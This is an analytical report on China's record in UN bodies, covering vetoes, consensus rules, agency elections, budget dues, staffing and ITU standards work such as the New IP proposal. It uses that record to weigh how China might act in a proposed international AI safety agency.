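# China's conduct in UN technical bodies and consensus forums, and what it suggests for an AI safety agency

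## The fear of deadlock and dilution, and how UN bodies decide

Some proposals for an international artificial intelligence (AI) safety agency, which would assess the dangers of advanced AI, set safety rules and perhaps check compliance, include China as a founding member. Critics fear that China would then keep the agency from deciding anything, or bargain its rules down until they required little of anyone. No such agency exists, so the debate draws on the closest evidence, which is China's record in the bodies it already belongs to. The People's Republic of China has sat in the United Nations (UN) since 1971 and holds one of the five permanent seats on the Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for peace and security.

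The critics fear two different failures. Deadlock occurs when a body fails to decide because one or more members withhold agreement. Dilution occurs when negotiators weaken a text or rule to reach agreement.

The Security Council deadlocked on 17 September 2026 over a US draft resolution to extend for a year the mandate of a panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China voted against, and a permanent member's vote against is a veto. Both governments hold that the sanctions ended permanently in October 2025, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), while Britain, France and Germany hold that they had lawfully restored them. Diplomats said that China and Russia had earlier turned down eight candidates for the panel, and that the Iran sanctions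 committee had no chair and could not work because Council members could not agree on who should chair the Council's committees.

Foot and Haug's *Towards a UN with Chinese characteristics?* describes a case of dilution from December 2024, when the UN Security Council was renewing the mandate of its mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. China, with Russian support, resisted stronger wording on the protection of civilians, arguing that the host government should decide how to protect its own people. The two states also weakened the references to the Council's agenda on women in armed conflict. The Council still renewed the mandate, so a count of adopted resolutions would not show the dilution.

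### China's entry and its growing role

Until 1971 the Republic of China, whose government had retreated to Taiwan in 1949, held China's seat. The Assembly voted year after year on whether to transfer it, and the margin narrowed. The Lowy Institute's *Mixed report card* recounts that in 1961 the United States secured a ruling that the transfer was an "important question", which meant it needed a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one. In October 1971 two-thirds of the voting states backed Resolution 2758, which recognised the People's Republic as the only legitimate representative of China.

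For about a decade after taking its UN seat, China did little there. Its delegates in the Security Council often attended votes without taking part, which showed their rejection of the system but let the Council proceed. As China opened its economy, they began to abstain instead. China began to help pay for peacekeeping in 1982, and in 1992 it voted for the UN mission in Cambodia and sent 800 engineering personnel. By 2019 it was the second-largest contributor to the UN's regular budget.

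China's use of the veto grew later and more abruptly. Foot and Haug count 6 Chinese vetoes between 1971 and 2010 and 14 between 2011 and 2024. They trace the change largely to the 2011 intervention in Libya, which ended in the overthrow and death of Muammar Gaddafi. China then cast most of its vetoes on Syria, to protect a sitting government from the same outcome. Its greater activity did not bring a matching gain in influence. The Lowy Institute compared voting in the General Assembly from 2000 to 2020 and found that, after 2015, China moved towards the positions of low- and middle-income countries, while their positions did not change.

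### What one state can do under each rule

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, and under the United Nations Charter a majority of those present and voting decides ordinary questions, so one state cannot block a resolution. It can lobby, propose amendments and ask for separate votes on single paragraphs. If it loses, it can usually disregard the result, because the Assembly makes only recommendations on most matters. Votes on disarmament resolutions are routine. At the Assembly's eightieth session, its disarmament committee voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted, and on 160 separate paragraphs, according to Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*.

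The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly for important questions, including the budget, the admission of members and recommendations on peace and security. If all 193 members vote, 65 votes against are enough to defeat a proposal. China has one vote, so its power to block under this rule depends on its allies, chiefly the G77 and China, the negotiating group of developing countries it aligns itself with.

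Consensus gives a single state far more power than majority voting does. A text is adopted by consensus if no member formally objects. This is a weaker condition than unanimity, because a state can dislike a text but let it pass and record its reservations. In July 2023 China and ten other states let a report of the UN's cyber security working group pass, then reserved the right to "interpret or reject" its provisions on subjects such as human rights and humanitarian law. The United States did something similar with the same group's final report in 2025, dissociating itself from paragraphs that mentioned gender and the UN's development goals. If a state objects, however, the text fails. The possibility of an objection gives each state bargaining power long before the final meeting, which is why consensus produces diluted texts as readily as deadlock.

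The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, is the standard warning about deadlock. Rule 18 of its rules of procedure requires consensus for all decisions, and it has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Ebo and Prizeman add that members can "hide behind" a lone objector whose view they share. States have sometimes taken a blocked text to the General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. They adopted the nuclear test ban treaty this way in 1996 and the Arms Trade Treaty, on conventional weapons, in 2013. Such a vote does not bind states that decline to join the treaty.

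In the Security Council, a substantive decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. An abstention by one of these five does not block it. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed. Council decisions bind every UN member, so each of the five can block the UN's strongest instrument.

A majority blocked by a veto can still sometimes act on its own. After a Russian veto ended the expert panel on North Korea in March 2024, a group of states set up their own monitoring team. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions the same arrangement as a possibility for Iran.

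The bodies in which China's conduct is most relevant to an AI safety agency use all of these rules.

| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Do the results bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | Yes, decisions bind all UN members |
| General Assembly | 193 | Majority; two-thirds on important questions | No, apart from internal matters such as the budget |
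| Human Rights Council | 47 | Majority | No |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 | Consensus | Its treaties bind states that join them |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, home of the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons | Nearly 130 | Consensus | Its protocols bind states that accept them |
| UN working group on cyber security, 2021–2025 | Open to all UN members | Consensus | No |
| UN committee on a cybercrime treaty | Open to all UN members | Consensus sought, then two-thirds | The treaty binds states that ratify it |
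| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 194 | Mostly consensus; votes for elections | Technical standards are voluntary; its treaties bind |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | More than 190 | Majority, or two-thirds for treaties; usually consensus | Health regulations bind members that do not opt out |
| Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 35 | Majority; two-thirds on some matters | Inspection agreements bind the states that sign them |
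| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 193 | Consensus sought, then two-thirds | The convention binds its parties |
| UN climate conferences | Nearly 200 | Consensus | The Paris Agreement binds parties to report, not to hit their targets |

Written rules overstate how often states vote. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, by Hovi and Sprinz, cites a database of international environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus is the formal rule in 47 per cent of cases and the actual practice in 79 per cent. The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, after a 48-hour delay. They have never adopted a decision this way, although several conferences ended without a substantive outcome. Most states judged that a result the nuclear powers opposed would be politically weak. The founders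 of a new agency could therefore write majority voting into its statute and still find that its members wait for everyone to agree.

### Wide membership and demanding rules

A reluctant member can weaken a rule without trying to block it. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal explained why in 1980, in what he called the law of the least ambitious programme. He assumed that an agreement needs the consent of all the significant parties and that each government judges it only by what it expects to gain. He concluded that "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

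Suppose five states are negotiating a common safety rule whose strictness can run from 0 (no rule) to 10. They prefer levels of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and each will accept any rule up to its preferred level but object to anything stricter. Under consensus the result is 2, because the state that prefers 2 objects to anything higher. Under majority voting the result is 6, because only the two strictest states would vote to raise it to 8 and only the two most lenient would vote to lower it to 4.

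If the state that prefers 2 is left out, consensus among the other four yields 4, twice the earlier level, but the excluded state is under no obligation. If it then adopts no safety rule at all, average strictness across the five still rises from 2 to 3.2, while the lowest level falls from 2 to 0. The smaller group has done better against a danger like pollution, where the average matters because harm adds up across countries, but worse if one careless country could cause the worst harm by itself.

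This is the trade-off between the breadth of an agreement and its depth. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that an institution that starts with a few committed members and admits others later will tend to achieve deeper cooperation than one that starts large. Club-style cooperation among established democracies reflects a similar preference for a small, committed membership. The Carnegie Endowment's *Four Contending US Approaches to Multilateralism* (2023) compares that model with a concert of major powers, which offers more capability but less solidarity.

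Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off appears only if all members must set their policy at the same level. Many treaties do not require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, gave its members different limits on greenhouse gas emissions. If each of the five states could sign up to a separate level, including the most reluctant one would not lower the others' commitments. In Gilligan's model, each government cuts its own harmful activity in return for cuts by others, so leaving a state out reduces what the rest can gain without making the agreement deeper. Gilligan also doubted the voting part of the argument, since a state that loses an international vote can refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. The 6 in the example is therefore an upper estimate.

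How far Gilligan's answer applies to AI depends on the kind of rule. National ceilings on a measurable quantity can differ between states, but a ban on a particular type of system or a common inspection procedure is the same for every state, so the older argument still applies to those rules.

There is little statistical evidence on whether agreements become shallower as they add members. The working paper *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* covers the world trade regime and uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from features such as their size and distance. Both the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, were deepest when they had the fewest members, and their measured effect on trade faded as more countries joined. That fits a trade-off between depth and breadth, but the same pattern could arise if later members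 took on lighter duties while the founders kept theirs. In that case, the agreements would be no shallower for the founders.

Hovi and Sprinz point out that Underdal's law is also limited by the default that applies when members don't agree. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, no single member could lift them, because any permanent member could veto their repeal. The Iran panel had the opposite default. Its mandate lasted a year and needed a new vote to continue, so states that wanted to end it had only to refuse to renew it. An agency whose inspection powers expired unless members renewed them would give its least willing member a new veto at each renewal.

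Reluctant states also give way. In the 1980s the United Kingdom was the least ambitious of the governments negotiating a European directive on pollution from large combustion plants, and the directive required unanimous approval. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it conceded.

### Three tests for the record

A list of Chinese objections proves little by itself, because every major power objects to something. One test is whether China obstructs more than other powers do. Since the Cold War, China has used its veto far more than France and the United Kingdom, which the Lowy Institute found had cast none in that period. It has used it less than Russia, which also vetoed drafts on Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia without Chinese support. Other states blocked consensus in the best-known disarmament failures: Iran, North Korea and Syria on the Arms Trade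 Treaty, the United States at the 2015 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, and Russia at the next one in 2022. These comparisons leave out any state that stayed silent and relied on another's objection, and they do not account for how often a proposal affected a given state's interests.

Measuring dilution requires comparing the first draft with the final text. The difference shows China's effect only if the record also shows who asked for each change, as it does for the Congo mandate, where China and Russia acted together. Sponsors may pad a first draft with demands they expect to trade away, which makes the loss look larger than it was. Changes in China's favour can also reverse later. The slogan "community of shared future" entered Assembly resolutions in 2015, but its use declined after the United States and others organised against it.

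Underdal later narrowed his law to "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, took effect even though the United States had repudiated it. China was not pivotal to the Iran vote, since Russia's veto alone would have defeated the draft, but China's vote did spare Russia from standing alone. In a body with no formal veto, whether China is pivotal depends on what it controls. An agreement on a technology that Chinese firms build at the frontier may need China's consent in practice, whatever the voting rule.

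## Elections, budget payments and staff posts

A state can gain influence over a UN body without blocking or rewriting anything, by supplying its head, money or staff, though none of these gives the state a veto. An agency's head runs the secretariat, its permanent staff, and so influences what members hear about, who gets into the building and when auditors visit. Fung and Lam (2021) report in *Staffing the United Nations* that Chinese elites have identified placing Chinese nationals in the UN civil service as a source of influence, and that China has mainly sought the top executive posts.

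### How a leadership campaign runs

The posts at stake are mostly at the UN's 15 specialized agencies, self-governing organisations with their own members, budgets and heads. A campaign starts when a government nominates a candidate before a deadline. For the 2020 election at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the agency for patents, trademarks and copyright, the deadline was 30 December 2019, and WIPO's official report lists ten nominees. Some governments nominate an insider and others a politician, and China has done both. Its WIPO candidate, Wang Binying, had worked at the agency for 28 years and was one of its deputy heads. Its 2019 candidate to lead the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Qu Dongyu, was a vice-minister of agriculture.

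A candidate then needs regional backing. A UN regional group can deliver a block of votes if it agrees on one candidate, but its votes split if it has several. Four of the ten WIPO nominees came from Asia (China, Japan, Kazakhstan and Singapore), so China could not count on its own region's votes. Candidates with little support tend to withdraw before the vote, and after each withdrawal governments bargain over how the withdrawn candidate's government will vote.

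*China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies* (Lam and Fung, 2020) reports that China forgave Cameroon's debt the month before Cameroon withdrew its candidate to lead the FAO. The timing is suggestive, but China also cancels African debts when no election is near. US officials, whose government opposed China's candidate, Qu, also said that China had threatened to cut off key exports from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay unless they backed him.

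The secret ballot protects small states from this kind of pressure, because a government can accept a favour and still vote as it likes without anyone being able to check. One allegation from the FAO election is more serious than the stories about loans and trade because, if true, it means that some delegates' votes were not secret. *The Instrument and the Architect* (Maan, 2026), a brief from an Indian military think tank that is sharply critical of China, says journalists heard from several sources that delegates from developing countries had been told to photograph their ballots to prove how they voted.

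### The WIPO election of 2020

A Coordination Committee of 83 states nominates WIPO's head by secret ballot, with one vote per state and a simple majority needed to win, according to *WIPO's Director General for the Next Six Years Nominated*. The full membership then confirms the nominee. It had never rejected one since the agency's creation in 1967, Associated Press (2020) noted, so in practice the committee's vote decided who got the job.

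The United States had failed to prevent Qu's election at the FAO in June 2019. In January 2020 the State Department assigned Mark Lambert, previously its special envoy for North Korea, to counter Chinese influence in international organisations, according to BloombergQuint's *U.S.-China Rivalry Spills Into Geneva Vote on Obscure UN Agency*. South China Morning Post's *China says US is trying to block its candidate* reported that the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said on 13 February that Washington was following the WIPO race "very, very closely". Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser, wrote in the Financial Times that giving a representative of China control of WIPO would be "a terrible mistake". Four senators from both parties sent Pompeo a letter to the same effect on 3 March, the day before the vote, IPWatchdog (2020) reported.

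The United States argued that China stole intellectual property and so should not run the agency that protects it. Many Western governments joined the United States in backing Daren Tang, the head of Singapore's intellectual property office, according to Malay Mail (2020).

China's ambassador in Geneva, Chen Xu, publicly condemned what he called a US "attack" on China's candidate, Wang (Associated Press, 2020). *A dirty US fight to control WIPO*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, attributed Wang's defeat to an American smear campaign. China had a large stake in WIPO, since almost half of the world's patent applications in 2018 came from China. Lam and Fung wrote on the eve of the vote that Beijing was reportedly offering investment and jobs in return for support.

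Six of the ten nominees remained when the committee met on 4 March 2020. Kazakhstan's candidate withdrew before the first round, Peru's left the race after coming last in that round, and Colombia's and Ghana's withdrew before the second. Tang then beat Wang by 55 votes to 28, WIPO announced. The French analyst François Godement (2020) called it "a crushing defeat" for China.

The American campaign may have decided the result, since Wang had until recently been the front runner, according to the South China Morning Post. The secret ballot makes this hard to establish, because nobody outside the committee knows which states changed their minds. Tang was also a serious candidate in his own right, from an Asian state on good terms with both powers. China campaigned hard, but its economic weight and whatever it offered won Wang only a third of the committee's votes.

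China accepted the result. Chen congratulated Tang, according to *Singaporean nominated as IP body chief* (Zhang, 2020) in the state-owned China Daily. When Tang sought a second term in 2026, the committee renominated him by 81 votes to 2, according to WIPO's record, and China had no candidate in the vote.

### Why China won at the FAO

Qu won the FAO post with 108 of 191 votes against a French and a Georgian candidate. He would have won even if the other 83 votes had all gone to one rival, so a divided opposition does not explain his win.

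The electorate is a better explanation. Every FAO member can vote, and most are developing countries that trade with China, borrow from it and negotiate alongside it in the G77. The agency's focus on agriculture also helped Qu. *China's Expanding Engagement with the United Nations Development Pillar* (Baumann, Haug and Weinlich, 2022) notes that some observers saw his election as China bringing its undisputed experience in agricultural development to the UN, while Western commentary concentrated on the hard-driving campaign. At WIPO, the main complaint against China concerned intellectual property, the agency's own field. The American effort there was also better organised, although the FAO defeat had partly prompted it.

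Sitting heads rarely face contests like these. Qu ran unopposed in 2023 and won 168 of 182 votes. In November 2026 Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States, also unopposed, won a second term as head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications and radio frequencies, with 164 of 173 votes, according to an ITU announcement carried by Business News This Week (2026). These large majorities mostly reflect the lack of rivals, so they are weak evidence of either country's popularity.

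### From four agencies to one

In March 2020 Chinese nationals headed four of the 15 specialized agencies. Only one of the four still has a Chinese head.

| Agency | Chinese head in March 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Agriculture Organization | Qu Dongyu | In office until 2027 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Fang Liu | Left in 2021; Juan Carlos Salazar of Colombia took over |
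| UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) | Li Yong | Left in 2021; Gerd Müller of Germany took over |
| International Telecommunication Union | Zhao Houlin | Left at the end of 2022; Doreen Bogdan-Martin took over |

Sources disagree about whether any other state matched China's four. Maan says none did. Mark Magnier of the South China Morning Post wrote in 2020 that the United States also held four, and that a victory for Wang would have taken China to five.

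The decline came about because Fang, Li and Zhao each left at the end of a second term, not because they lost elections, and China has not won the leadership of another agency since. Qu's second term ends in 2027, and he cannot stand for a third.

The ITU elections of 2026 followed the same pattern. Members filled five senior posts and none went to a Chinese national, Business News This Week reported. China did keep its seat on the 48-member Council, which governs the ITU between its main conferences, and Jianjun Cheng of China won a place on the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which hears appeals in disputes over the radio rules. Both positions are less prominent than the top job, but they give China a part in the agency's routine decisions. So do the technical proposals that Chinese firms and ministries submit, whoever heads the agency.

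The UN Secretary-General appoints the heads of many offices and can reject China's candidate without a vote. In 2019 China nominated Andy Tsang, a former Hong Kong police chief, to lead the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, but António Guterres appointed Ghada Waly of Egypt.

### What Chinese heads did in office

The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government. Critics say that Chinese officials in the UN do so anyway, and the evidence varies widely in quality.

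The best-documented case concerns Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who headed the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. In April 2017 he ordered the removal of Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist, from UN premises in New York, although Isa was accredited to a UN forum on indigenous peoples. Wu has described his own loyalty, saying that, as a Chinese international civil servant, on questions of sovereignty and security "we will undoubtedly defend our country's interests".

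In January 2020, when Fang Liu of China headed ICAO, the agency blocked the Twitter accounts of scholars, analysts and US congressional staff who had asked whether it would include Taiwan in its covid planning. Agencies with leaders from other countries also exclude Taiwan, so the exclusion does not depend on having a Chinese head.

Another ICAO episode is more ambiguous. In 2016 hackers from a group linked to China broke into the agency's computer systems. Its technology team concealed the source and scale of the attack, and critics blame Fang for the delay in disclosing it. But there is no evidence that anyone covered up the breach for China's sake, and managers of any nationality have reasons to hide an embarrassing security failure.

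The same difficulty arises at the FAO. Qu asked the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN's independent oversight body, to postpone its evaluation of his reforms until 2024, by which time he had secured a second term. The request helped Qu, but it is much less clear that it helped China. An incumbent from any country might have made the same request.

Other claims are harder to tie to an agency's head. US officials warned FAO delegates in June 2019, the month of Qu's election, that China-led agencies had shown a bias towards Chinese foreign policy. In 2020 Lam and Fung cited praise for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects, from the UN's children's fund and its refugee agency as a sign of what well-placed officials could do for Beijing. But an American headed the children's fund at the time and an Italian headed the refugee agency, so a Chinese director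 does not explain the praise.

The most systematic evidence comes from the wording of UN documents. *Mapping China's influence at the United Nations* (Lam and Fung, 2024) found, according to Maan's summary, that Chinese ideological phrases occur more densely in the reports of bodies whose leaders are aligned with China. This correlation could arise because leaders introduce the phrases, or because China seeks posts in bodies whose work already suits its programmes. Phrases in reports are also weak evidence that decisions changed.

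Maan concedes that no single case proves that China has captured an agency, but argues that the cases together form a pattern. A proper test would require collecting comparable acts by American, French or Japanese heads, which Maan does not attempt. The cases do suggest that the risk is greatest on subjects where China sees its sovereignty at stake, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs, since those are where Chinese heads acted most clearly in line with Beijing.

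### How the UN sets each member's dues

An assessed contribution is the share of a UN budget that a member is obliged to pay. The General Assembly sets these shares every three years, using a formula that starts from each country's share of the world's gross national income, averaged over several years. The formula then lowers the share of countries with heavy foreign debt or low income per person and spreads the difference among the other members. No state pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent of the regular budget, and only the United States pays the maximum.

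China's share of the UN regular budget rose from 2.053 per cent in 2006 to 20.004 per cent in 2026. Its economy grew much faster than the world's, and as its people became richer it lost most of its low-income discount. The rise is poor evidence of a plan to buy influence, because any country with China's growth would have received a similar bill. Baumann and colleagues explain that assessed contributions are meant to keep money and influence apart, since members jointly decide, usually by consensus, how much each owes and how the UN spends the money. They add that a larger share can still bring general weight in those decisions.

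A state has more control over its voluntary payments to the UN than its compulsory ones, because it can earmark voluntary grants for particular projects. China gives far less voluntary money than the United States. Maan puts their total payments to the UN system in 2024, compulsory and voluntary together, at $2.48 billion for China and $14.26 billion for the United States.

China has nonetheless gained a lot of control with modest sums. In 2016 it set up the UN Peace and Development Trust Fund with a pledge of $200 million over ten years. China is the only contributor, and Chinese officials fill four of the five seats on the steering committee, which advises the Secretary-General on what to finance. Lam and Fung compare this with a Japanese fund for human security, whose advisers come from various countries.

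The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) allots voting shares according to contributions, which is unusual in the UN system. In July 2025 China was its sixth-largest donor, with a pledge of $87 million for 2025–2027. As a developing country, China is also one of its leading borrowers and has drawn about $1.31 billion in cheap loans, roughly three and a half times what it has paid in since 1981.

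### Late payment and American arrears

Member states owe their dues early in the year, but the UN must pay its staff every month. Only 55 states paid their 2026 regular-budget dues in full within the 30-day window, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Many others pay in instalments. The UN normally covers the gap from reserves, but Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* reported that it began 2026 with none. Since the United States and China together owe 42 per cent of the $3.45 billion regular budget, the UN's cash depends heavily on when those two governments pay.

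On 1 July 2026 the UN warned that it would face a cash crisis in September without American and Chinese money, and that even with both payments it would run out at the end of the year, according to RIA Novosti's *ООН без взносов США и Китая в сентябре ждет кризис* (2026). By 2 September China had completed its payments for the year, which came to more than $641 million. The UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said the full payment was a great help, as ABC Color's *China salda su deuda con la ONU* (2026) reported. China was the 133rd member to pay in full, so well over half of the membership had paid before it.

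When late payments leave the UN short of cash, it freezes hiring and postpones work, and so ends the year with part of its budget unspent. A rule some 75 years old required it to return the unspent amount as credits to members, including those in arrears, even if it had never received the money. Late payers could thus force a cut in spending and then receive a discount on their dues.

In June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial under which the UN returns only unspent funds it holds in cash. Without the change, the UN would have had to return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, the UN controller told reporters, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). It would also have had to return about $900 million of peacekeeping money that July.

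Some observers think China has delayed its UN payments on purpose. In 2023, late Chinese payments and unpaid American dues together caused a cash crisis, and UN departments froze hiring and postponed human rights work. The Chinese delays came after China had failed, in the General Assembly's budget committee, to block funding for human rights inquiries into Sudan, Ukraine and other places. If China paid late to put pressure on the UN, it achieved part of what it had failed to win in the committee. The evidence for intent is the order of events and the judgement of close observers. But the United States owed far more at the time, and a government can pay late for ordinary administrative reasons.

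Early in 2026 the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion to the regular budget, while the next-largest debtor, Venezuela, owed $38 million and had lost its vote in the General Assembly for falling two years behind, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. China had paid everything it owed up to the start of the year. The Trump administration paid no dues in 2025, a UN official said in The Independent's *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says*, and total unpaid dues more than doubled that year to a record $1.568 billion.

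The United States paid $725 million to the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping in September 2026, but it still owed over $4 billion. India's delegate complained in October that a single member owed more than 90 per cent of the regular-budget arrears. Peacekeeping arrears were worse, at $4.1 billion, and two members the delegate did not name owed about 88 per cent of that.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and commissions, nearly half of them at the UN. Lam and Fung argued in 2020 that China could fill the financial and leadership roles that the United States seemed to be abandoning. The budget record supports a narrower version of their argument. China's payment date became so important in 2026 because American arrears had used up the reserves that would otherwise have absorbed a delay of several months.

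### Staff posts and China's share of them

The UN Secretariat also sets a desirable range for the number of staff from each member state in the core professional posts that it distributes by nationality. The midpoint of the range gives 55 per cent of the weight to the country's share of the dues, 40 per cent to membership, which counts equally for every state, and 5 per cent to population. The range extends 15 per cent either side of the midpoint, with adjustments for small countries.

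If there were 1,000 such posts, China's 20 per cent share of the dues would be worth 110 of them. Its population, about 17 per cent of the world's, would add about 9 and its membership 2, giving a midpoint of about 121 and a range of about 103 to 139. At China's 2006 share of the dues, the midpoint would have been roughly 23, so its entitlement has risen about fivefold.

China's staffing has not kept up, and in recent years the Secretariat has classed it as under-represented, which means below the bottom of its range. Maan reports that the number of Chinese nationals working for the UN and its agencies grew by 187 per cent between 2005 and 2023, from 579 to 1,664, while total staff grew by 131 per cent. China's share of the workforce therefore rose by only about a quarter, while its share of the budget rose several times over. Maan presents the increase in staff as part of a long-term effort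 to capture UN institutions, but a government with that aim would presumably have filled at least the posts that the UN's formula allots it.

Part of the shortfall has practical causes. Courtney Fung, writing for Good Authority in 2019, listed language barriers, suspicion about the allegiance of Chinese nationals, and a poor fit between UN recruitment and China's own personnel system, and noted that other countries face the same problems. Top posts are easier to win quickly because a government can put its full diplomatic effort behind one candidate, whereas building a corps of experienced mid-level officials takes decades. These officials draft reports, plan inspections and know the procedures, and China still has fewer of them in the UN Secretariat than its dues would justify.

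## Technical standards proposals at the International Telecommunication Union

Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), rather than its staff, write its technical standards, which are detailed specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. Engineers from governments, telecom operators and manufacturers propose, edit and approve the texts in the ITU's standardization sector, ITU-T. China has an advantage in numbers here that it lacks in the UN Secretariat. It is known for sending the largest delegation to the ITU's study groups, according to *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*.

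### How a contribution becomes a standard

The process starts when a government or member company submits a paper, called a contribution, to a study group. Each study group is a committee that covers a subject such as future networks or security. If the delegates agree that the idea deserves a standard, they open a work item and appoint an editor, who revises the draft as further contributions arrive. If members doubt that a subject is ready for a standard, they can set up a focus group, which studies the subject but cannot approve a standard.

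A finished draft can be approved in one of two ways. For most purely technical texts, the study group gives its "consent" and opens a "Last Call", a short period for members to comment before the text takes effect. Texts that touch on regulation or policy go through the Traditional Approval Process. The ITU first asks all member states whether the study group may consider approval, and at least 70 per cent of the replies must be in favour. Delegates then work through the comments at a meeting and seek full consensus. Approved texts, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a buyer writes them into a contract.

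The 70 per cent threshold applies only to the states that reply, and few do. Before a meeting in September 2019, the ITU consulted its members on four texts about ITU-T's own procedures. Only 19 states replied, according to ITU's *Report of the fourth TSAG meeting* (2019), so 14 favourable replies would have been enough in a union of more than 190 members. Russia took the opportunity to propose most of the notable amendments to the two texts that governed how ITU-T cites and reuses other organisations' documents.

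Staff and money help most at the drafting stage. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) point out in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that people who write the early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final standard. They cite an estimate that a company may spend more than $300,000 a year to keep one engineer active in such committees, and the Chinese government helps its companies with the cost. Large delegations also have an advantage during the meetings. At the September 2019 meeting, the United States complained of too many extra evening and lunchtime sessions, and a delegation of one or two people cannot attend them all.

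A small group of objectors can delay or narrow a proposal. Study Group 13, which covers future networks, put off three proposed work items until July 2020 because each needed more detail. In September 2019, the advisory group that oversees the study groups dealt with two contested proposals for focus groups.

Nine Chinese organisations and the South Korean operator KT made a second request for a focus group on quantum information technology. Canada and the United Kingdom wanted to record the option of leaving the work to the existing study groups. After three side meetings, the delegates agreed to create the group on revised terms. China proposed a Chinese professor as chair, and other proposals included co-chairs from the United States and Russia.

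The other proposal, for a group on AI and shared data, came from the XPRIZE Foundation, an American organiser of technology competitions whose partners included research institutes in Canada and South Korea. Many members supported it, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia objected that its scope was too broad. China also wanted a narrower scope and asked what problem the group would solve. The meeting put off the decision. Western governments thus used the need for consensus to delay an AI proposal that China had not sponsored.

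### What New IP would have changed

The same meeting received a Chinese proposal to redesign the basic rules of the internet. Under the Internet Protocol (IP), every packet of data carries a numerical address that routers use to send it towards its destination. The protocol works over almost any kind of network but does not guarantee when a packet will arrive. Engineers maintain it in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body in which governments have no special status.

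In *New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019), the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, the equipment maker Huawei and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed that ITU-T take on the "top-down design for the future network" in its next four-year work period. They argued that the internet was designed with only telephones and computers in mind, that new kinds of network risked becoming isolated from one another, and that security and trust were too weak. Huawei also gave a tutorial on its design.

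| Feature | Today's internet | New IP |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | Numbers of fixed length that identify points on the network | Addresses of variable length that could also identify a service, a piece of content or a person |
| Timing | No guaranteed delivery time | Delivery within set limits |
| Security | Separate protocols add it where operators choose to use them | Built into the network, including checks that senders are who they claim to be |
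| Service | The same general service for most traffic | Users could request a customised service from the network |

Huawei used remote surgery as its example of timing requirements. Commands would have to arrive within 50 milliseconds, and their delay would have to vary by less than 200 microseconds.

The advisory group did not adopt the proposal. It asked the IETF and all the study groups for comments, and ITU's *LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019) gave the IETF until 10 February 2020 to reply.

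### The engineers' objections

The main technical objection was that the new network might be unable to exchange traffic with the old one, which could have created the isolated networks the proposal was meant to prevent. The proposed addresses could contain existing IP addresses, but the proposal did not explain how the two systems would work together, according to *An Analysis of the “New IP” Proposal to the ITU-T* (Sharp, 2020), a discussion paper for the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the IETF. The internet links more than 60,000 separately run networks. Its operators are still moving from version 4 of the protocol to version 6, and New IP would have required another migration, involving tens of billions of devices.

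Sharp also argued that a new protocol would not remove the real obstacle to guaranteed delivery times. In the 1990s the IETF designed a way for applications to reserve network capacity. Some companies used it on their own networks, but it never became a general internet service, largely because networks run by different businesses would have had to track the reserved capacity and bill each other for it. Several standards bodies, including one of ITU-T's own study groups, were already working on timed delivery for factories and similar sites.

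The Internet Society added that physics limits how fast any network can be. Light travels only about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so no protocol can deliver data across an ocean in that time. This objection applies only to the tightest latency targets, since light can travel thousands of kilometres in 50 milliseconds.

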